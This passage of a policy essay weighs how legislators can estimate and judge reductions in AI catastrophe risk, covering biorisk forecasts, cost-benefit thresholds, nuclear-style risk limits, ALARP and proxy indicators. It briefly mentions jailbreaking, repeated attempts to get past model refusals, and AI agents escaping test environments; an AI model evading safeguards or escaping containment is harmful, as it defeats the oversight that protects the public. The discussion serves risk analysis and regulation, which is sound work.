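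Reporting can help prevent a first catastrophe only if smaller incidents precede it. The recipients also have to understand the report and act on it. In June, OpenAI's responders advised that the tests behind the Hugging Face attack could continue, so requiring OpenAI to tell the government then would have helped only if officials had judged the danger better than the responders did.

No direct evidence shows how far AI incident reporting lowers the probability of a catastrophe. A good system should produce more reports at first, so officials could learn more from how quickly other companies fix a reported flaw and how often the same failure recurs than from the number of reports.

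### The 2025 forecast of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the most detailed numerical estimate of what AI safeguards might achieve. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Among the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths worldwide in 2028.

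The researchers asked the experts how this estimate would change in 13 scenarios where AI had gained a particular capability. For two further scenarios, in which AI let 10% or 50% of non-experts make living influenza virus, they also asked about the effect of safeguards. The table shows the experts' median answers.

| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular AI capability | 0.3% |
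| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards lower the probability from 1.25% to 0.4%, which is 0.85 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 68%. That removes about nine tenths of the increase that the experts attributed to the capability. The 1.5% that appears shortly before the 0.4% in the study's abstract belongs to a different scenario, so subtracting 0.4% from it gives the wrong reduction, 1.1 points.

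The safeguards were also far stricter than any existing law. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a scenario in which all frontier models would have closed weights and protection against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Major economies would also require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A legislature can't claim the full reduction for a law that requires only screening, or for one that applies only in its own country. It also can't divide the 0.85 points between the measures, because each may depend on the other.

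Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. Suppose three experts give a risk of 0.2%, 1% and 5% without a policy, and 0.1%, 0.9% and 0.4% with it. The median falls from 1% to 0.4%, a difference of 0.6 percentage points, but two of the three experts expect a reduction of 0.1 points. Organisers should calculate each person's own reduction before combining the answers.

A later survey suggests that the large reduction depends on AI becoming much more useful in the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial before they were known. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the three central tasks, but 5.2% did. The virology experts were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

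Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The survey counted accidents as well as attacks, and an outbreak qualified if it caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Almost half of the 65 did not change their estimate, which is reasonable if they thought novices accounted for little of the risk.

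Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what their estimates would be if a new trial found a larger effect. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier study. But the forecasters expected only 7% to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. If they are right, safeguards that stop AI from helping novices can remove only a small part of the risk for now. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, though, and the trial did not test skilled groups.

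### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

A conditional forecast gives the probability of a catastrophe if a policy is adopted, but a legislature needs to know how much adopting the policy would change that probability. The forecast can be a poor guide to this effect because governments often act when they see danger, so the adoption of a policy is itself evidence about the danger.

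Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will prove very dangerous over the next five years. A law would cut the probability of catastrophe by 40% either way, but the legislature is much more likely to pass it if the danger is high.

| | AI very dangerous | AI less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Catastrophe without the law | 10% | 1% |
| Catastrophe with the law | 6% | 0.6% |

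Passing the law regardless of how dangerous AI is would lower the probability of catastrophe from 5.5% to 3.3%. But if the law passes, AI is probably very dangerous, so a perfectly accurate forecaster would give a higher probability of catastrophe than if it fails. The probability is (0.8 × 6%) + (0.2 × 0.6%), or 4.9%, if the law passes, and (0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 1%), or 2.8%, if it fails. A careless reader of these forecasts would wrongly conclude that the law causes catastrophes.

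Forecasters can also overestimate a law's effect. Countries that pass strict AI laws may have more careful companies and better hospitals, so forecasters might credit the law with safety that the country would have had anyway. The mitigation scenario in the MIT Delphi study has this problem too.

The Forecasting Research Institute partly avoided the problem by holding AI's capability fixed. The experts compared two worlds in which half of non-experts could make influenza virus, one with the safeguards and one without. But they may have made other assumptions about those worlds. If major economies had all agreed to require screening, they would probably also be cooperating on disease surveillance, and an expert who took that into account would overestimate the safeguards' effect. An expert who assumed that governments had acted because of a recent attack would underestimate it.

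If AI matches top virologists by early 2026, it is probably also better at other things that could help an attacker. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may include the effect of those abilities, so preventing AI from troubleshooting virology experiments might not bring the risk back to 0.3%.

### Asking questions that isolate the policy

Forecasters can get closer to a causal estimate by considering cases where a policy's adoption depends on something unrelated to the danger. For example, they can estimate the probability of catastrophe if a bill passes by one vote and if it fails by one vote. The world should be almost the same in both cases up to the vote, so most of the difference between the two estimates should come from the law. The method works less well if a narrow victory makes the law easier to repeal or companies less willing to obey it.

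A lottery would give a cleaner estimate of a policy's effect. Suppose a government announced a 10% chance that it would decide on a policy by tossing a coin. Forecasters would estimate the probability of catastrophe under each result of the toss, and the organisers would cancel those forecasts if the government decided in the usual way. The result of the toss wouldn't depend on the level of danger, so the difference between the two probabilities would be the forecasters' estimate of the policy's effect. Few governments would decide on an important safety law this way, and one coin toss could not show whether a forecast about a rare catastrophe was right.

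Randomising the start date of a policy is more realistic. The American DNA policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, and 200 suppliers could be divided at random into early and late groups. Testers would send each supplier a harmless order that a good screening system should catch. If 30% of the early group and 70% of the late group filled the order, screening would have cut the success rate of such orders by 57%. The test would measure compliance and effectiveness together, and the results would be available within months.

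Such a trial would not measure displacement, because testers who were refused would not look for another supplier, as a determined attacker might. It also would not show how many attackers exist, or how many would give up if they expected screening. Analysts would still need expert judgement to estimate these, but they could ask narrower questions than how likely a catastrophe is, such as what share of attackers who were refused DNA in the United States would find it elsewhere within a year.

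## Deciding whether a reduction in risk is enough

Legislators with an estimate that a law would cut the yearly risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point still have to decide whether that reduction is enough to justify the law. Regulators of factories and nuclear plants have dealt with the same problem for decades. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes three ways to decide. Officials can compare what a safety measure costs with the harm it prevents, set a maximum permitted risk, or require the best available technology.

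HSE found faults in all three tests. Comparing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk. Fixed limits can lead officials to plan for unrealistic worst cases, and a technology rule could force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories. British regulators therefore combine the tests and add caution where the evidence is poor.

### What a policy must achieve to pay for itself

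A policy is worth its cost if

reduction in yearly probability × loss from the catastrophe > yearly cost

Suppose a policy costs $1 billion a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. To break even, the policy has to cut the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That is a tenth of the risk if the baseline is 1% a year, and all of it if the baseline is 0.1%. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the scaled American threshold, the policy would have to cut the yearly probability by a full percentage point.

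This calculation is useful because analysts only have to judge whether the policy's effect is above or below 0.1 points. But the break-even point depends heavily on what they count. The table assumes that the $1 trillion consists of $500 billion in damage and 50,000 deaths valued at $10 million each.

| Assumption | Yearly cost | Loss | Cut needed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1bn | $1tn | 0.1 |
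| The policy also delays useful products worth $4bn a year | $5bn | $1tn | 0.5 |
| Each death counts as $20m | $1bn | $1.5tn | 0.067 |
| Deaths in large disasters get extra weight | $1bn | $4.9tn | 0.021 |
| Losses start at $1tn and follow a power law, exponent 2.4 | $1bn | $3.5tn on average | 0.029 |
| The same, exponent 2.21 | $1bn | $5.8tn on average | 0.017 |

Analysts can easily leave forgone benefits out of a policy's estimated cost because no government department pays for them. If a rule delays a model that would have helped scientists find new drugs, part of the loss falls on the patients those drugs would have treated. A policy can also have side benefits, such as less ordinary cybercrime, and analysts should subtract their value from the estimated cost.

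Governments disagree about the value of preventing a death. HSE valued it at about £1 million in 2001, but accepted that higher values were appropriate for risks people especially fear. In 1980, the committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor safety proposed spending up to $5 million to prevent an immediate death but only $1 million to prevent a death from cancer years later. According to the NRC's history of its safety goals, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the committee also wanted to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. It proposed a coefficient of 1.2, which, used as an exponent, makes 50,000 deaths in one disaster count as much as about 435,000 separate deaths. HSE later moved away from such weighting. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, it mentions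 research that questioned the practice and prefers to use the unweighted expected number of deaths.

The last two rows drop the assumption that every catastrophe costs the same, using the two exponents from the terrorism data. A few enormous disasters raise the average loss, so a smaller reduction in risk can justify the policy's cost. If the exponent were 2, the average would have no limit unless the analyst set a maximum possible loss, and the answer would depend on that maximum. The average would be about $4.7 trillion with a maximum of $100 trillion, and $6.9 trillion with a maximum of $1,000 trillion. But these extreme losses add to a policy's benefit only if it helps prevent them. A rule that stops amateurs but doesn't affect hostile states may do nothing to prevent the worst disasters.

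The required reduction in risk varies almost thirtyfold across the table. Sponsors and opponents could each cite only the row that supports their position, so legislators should ask to see all the rows.

### Fixed limits on risk

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested judging reactors by how often accidents of different sizes could happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its final safety goals in 1986. Under one goal, a nearby resident's risk of dying from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents. A similar goal covers cancer. Engineers also use limits for events inside the plant. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American limits as one in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and one in a million for a large release of radiation. It describes these limits as requirements,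 although the NRC's safety goals are policy and not regulation.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has a limit for disasters. It uses an FN curve, which shows how often an activity might kill N or more people. HSE regards the risk of an accident killing at least 50 people at one industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the chemical and fuel plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. Later HSE guidance extends the limit to other death tolls by assuming that accidents killing ten times as many people should be ten times rarer. This gives a limit of one in 100,000 a year for 1,000 or more deaths, and one in 10 million a year for 100,000 or more.

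Limits on individual risk work badly for national catastrophes. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who distinguished risk to an individual from risk to society and observed that the two often conflict. HSE considers a risk of death below one in a million a year broadly acceptable for any one person. If all 69 million people in Britain faced a risk at that limit, an average of 69 would die each year, the same average toll as from a disaster that kills 1,000 people every 14 or 15 years. By the limit on the FN curve, that disaster would be thousands of times too frequent.

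To apply an FN limit to AI, officials would have to decide what counts as one site. If each developer counted as a site and could impose a one in 100,000 risk of 1,000 deaths, ten developers would bring the country's total risk to about one in 10,000. A limit for the whole industry would keep the total from rising with the number of developers, but somebody would have to divide it among competing companies, including foreign ones.

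In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, whose team published the expert survey, compares AI with nuclear power and says that other mature industries would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable. The arithmetic supports him. If each of about 94 American reactors had a one in a million yearly chance of a large release, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than 10%. But nuclear regulators work from calculations about particular plants, while the AI figures are averages of opinions about overlapping risks. The AI figures are therefore a good reason to investigate but a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model is above a legal limit.

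Until 1975, nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of an American nuclear reactor, so officials relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection. AI developers are in a similar position now, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that they mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on risk. A model reaches one developer's threshold, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, if it would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". This threshold doesn't cover how many people would try or how often they would succeed, so it can't show how much risk the company accepts.

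In 1980, the NRC's advisers partly avoided this problem by proposing limits on dangerous conditions inside the reactor as well as on deaths. An AI regulator could similarly limit how often agents escape their test environments. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million tasks without an escape. That is practical for a large company, provided it can detect escapes and the tasks resemble the work that concerns the regulator.

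### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators apply a principle called ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable", to risks that fall between those they ban and those they ignore. An English court explained the idea in a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. In the judgment quoted by HSE, the court held that a mine owner had to take a safety measure unless there was a "gross disproportion" between its cost and the risk it would remove.

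HSE guidance turns this into two questions for a company: what more could it do, and why hasn't it done it? The second question puts the burden of proof on the company, which can refuse a measure only if the cost exceeds the benefit by a wide margin. HSE mentions a factor of up to ten where the risk is close to intolerable. If a factor of ten applied to the $1 billion policy, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points, instead of 0.1, would be enough to require it.

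Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) doesn't consider whether a company can afford a safety measure, so small operators have to meet the same standard as large ones. California, by contrast, requires a published risk framework only from frontier AI developers with revenue above $500 million. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also tells inspectors to subtract any risk that a measure transfers to other people from the measure's benefit. Under that approach, if a strict AI rule sent customers to a less careful foreign developer, officials would have to count the added risk against the rule.

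*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends reducing AI risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), partly because ordinary risk assessment breaks down when a catastrophe seems infinitely bad. ALARP only partly solves this. If the harm is treated as infinite, no cost can be disproportionate to it, and companies would have to adopt every safety measure anyone proposed. Inspectors avoid the problem by first asking whether a company follows accepted good practice. For AI, regulators would need to establish what good practice is and revise it every few months.

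### Precaution when the evidence is poor

Precaution means acting against a serious danger before anyone has proved how large it is. HSE's version requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. Officials may then focus more on how bad an outcome would be than on how likely it is.

The clearest use of this approach in AI is for decisions that nobody can reverse. A developer who delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but can't take them back once people have copied them. Suppose a six-month delay for testing would cost $100 million in lost benefits, and there is a 1% chance that the tests would prevent a $50 billion disaster. The expected benefit is $500 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors the delay. A precautionary regulator would require the tests even if nobody could justify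 the 1% estimate.

Some people want to go further and prohibit certain capabilities or uses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories want clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that everyone would consider unacceptable. With a red line, officials don't have to estimate a probability, but they still need to be able to tell when a developer has crossed it.

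The usual objection to precaution is that the cautious choice is not always obvious. Delaying a model could prevent an attack, or it could deprive defenders of the tool that would have stopped one. Uncertainty about AI also won't disappear, so it could justify keeping a restriction forever. A precautionary law should therefore state what evidence would lead officials to relax it, and it should expire unless the legislature renews it.

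Legislators can also have reasons for caution that don't depend on the size of the risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure centres even though the recorded risk of death was low. The public expected especially high standards from people who look after children. Voters may similarly expect more of companies that endanger people without their consent.

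### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Multiplying probability by loss can seem to justify almost any policy if the loss is large enough. At $10 million per death, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3,400 trillion. A $1 billion policy would then be worth its cost if it cut the yearly probability of that outcome by one in 3.4 million, a reduction too small for anyone to detect. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of getting it seems worth the money.

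One approach is to ignore probabilities below some minimum, such as one in a million a year. This is simple, but a thousand separate dangers with that probability add up to about 0.1% a year, and an official who ignored each one would ignore the total. HSE also believes some consequences are too extreme to accept, however unlikely.

A better reply is that the same reasoning supports opposite policies. A licensing law might lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, or raise it by the same amount by slowing work on defences. If the evidence for both effects is equally weak, neither deserves any weight. Sponsors should have to show which step in a threat model the law acts on and why the law is more likely to help than harm.

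Legislators also have limited money. If spending $1 billion on disease surveillance would lower the chance of the same disaster by more than the proposed law would, the enormous loss is a reason to fund surveillance instead. When both policies address the same danger, the choice between them depends on how much each lowers the risk, whatever the size of the loss.

The objection is strong against a policy that is valuable only because it has a tiny chance of preventing extinction. It is weaker for national catastrophes in general, since the biosecurity experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% with more capable AI. Analysts can check how much a recommendation depends on extreme outcomes by repeating the break-even calculation, leaving out losses above, say, $10 trillion. If the policy's benefits no longer cover its costs, analysts should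 tell legislators before they vote.

### The RAND experts and what happened next

Experts in RAND's Delphi study judged which policies were promising, but their answers can't supply the missing figure for the reduction in risk. Romanosky and colleagues held all three rounds in January and February 2025, more than a year before they published the results. The experts preferred voluntary standards and incentives for disclosing risks over mandatory audits and standards. They rated government restrictions on who may develop or use AI among the least promising measures. They were uncertain whether most of the 11 categories of policy were desirable or feasible, and became more sceptical about feasibility during the study.

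RAND's summary gives cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control as examples of catastrophic harm, but doesn't give a number of deaths or a dollar amount. It also doesn't include how many of the 24 experts completed all three rounds. A secondhand summary of Romanosky and colleagues gives the number of experts as 16, which might be the number who finished. With so few experts, a ranking could change if three or four of them changed their minds.

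An earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), reached almost the opposite conclusion about audits. Experts considered 27 measures, and independent audits before a model's release were among the three that stood out. More than 60% of the experts agreed with such audits in each of four areas of risk. The two results are compatible because the 2024 survey was about effectiveness and technical feasibility, while political obstacles weighed heavily in the RAND study.

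Feasibility still matters to a campaigner who has to choose which measure to promote. Suppose an audit law has a 20% chance of passing and would cut the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points, while a voluntary standard has a 90% chance of adoption and would cut it by 0.02 points. The expected reduction is 0.04 points for the audit law and 0.018 for the standard, so the audit law is the better choice even though it is less feasible. A voluntary standard may be feasible because it requires little beyond what companies already planned to do.

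The experts' political judgements have had a mixed record since. California, New York and Illinois have all passed binding laws on frontier AI, and the Illinois law requires audits, which the experts had considered one of the least promising measures. But Romanosky and colleagues did expect progress to come mainly from states and voluntary action. Their experts also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years, and it is too early to judge that forecast. Illinois has shown that a state can pass an audit requirement, but its law takes effect in January 2027, so we don't yet know whether the audits will find anything.

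### Why quiet years settle so little

Legislators might hope to pass a law, wait and see whether it worked. For rare catastrophes, they would have to wait for centuries. Suppose the risk is 1% a year without a law, and supporters claim that the law halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, if they are right, and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, if the law does nothing. Dividing one by the other gives

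0.951 / 0.904 ≈ 1.05

Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favour the supporters' view by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1. Someone who started out undecided should now be 51% confident that the law works. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take almost 600 years without a catastrophe, and the technology and the law would have to stay the same throughout.

A catastrophe in the first year would not settle the question either. It would be twice as likely under a 1% risk as under a 0.5% risk, so it would count against the law by only two to one. Politicians would probably treat it as proof that the law had failed. Investigators could learn much more by finding which safeguards the attackers faced and why each one failed.

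### Measures that can stand in for the outcome

HSE recognises that a safety rule may take years to have its full effect, and suggests first checking whether companies have introduced the right measures. The nuclear industry also uses indirect indicators of safety. According to *Safety*, a statement by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade body, operators monitor performance in ten areas and hold regular emergency drills, some of which federal teams evaluate. Governments could use similar indicators for AI, but each indicator can improve while the risk of catastrophe stays the same.

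Test results are the quickest to collect. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests in a standard test one year and 99% the next. The share of requests that get through has fallen tenfold, from 10% to 1%, but if each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 500 attempts still has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one answer. Developers may also have trained the model on requests very like those in the test. Outside testers can partly correct for both problems by writing new requests and letting skilled people keep trying for days. Even a real improvement may achieve little if attackers can switch to an open-weight model.

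The number of problems that auditors find is harder to interpret. If it falls from 50 to five, the company may have fixed its weaknesses or the auditors may have become less thorough. A regulator could test the auditors by secretly planting harmless faults for them to find. If they found eight of ten planted faults and 12 real ones, there were probably about 15 real faults in all. The estimate would be too low if the real faults were harder to spot than the planted ones.

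Near misses are ambiguous in the opposite way, since a rising count may mean only better reporting. The time it takes a company to notice an incident may be more informative. It would be progress if OpenAI found cases like those of June 2026 within a day, instead of weeks or months later. But a company records no delay for an incident it never notices, so a regulator would need to stage some incidents to check whether the company detects them. Faster detection would also do little about an attack that causes most of its damage within an hour.

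Response drills test whether a country could keep a disaster below a threshold, but they can't show whether an attack has become less likely. If power company staff took 12 days to restore electricity in last year's exercise and eight days in this year's, they may have improved or they may have memorised the scenario. To find out which, organisers can change the scenario without warning, for instance by cutting off phones and fuel or banning an AI system the staff depend on. If restoration still takes eight days, analysts have a good reason to lower their estimate of the damage from a real blackout.

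These measures are most useful when they replace a guess about one step in a chain of causes. For example, harmless test orders to DNA suppliers can improve estimates of how often an attacker would obtain the material, but not estimates of displacement. Legislators should choose the measures and pass marks before the law takes effect, and have outsiders collect the results. Otherwise, a government that wanted to keep the law could wait to see which figures had improved and report only those.
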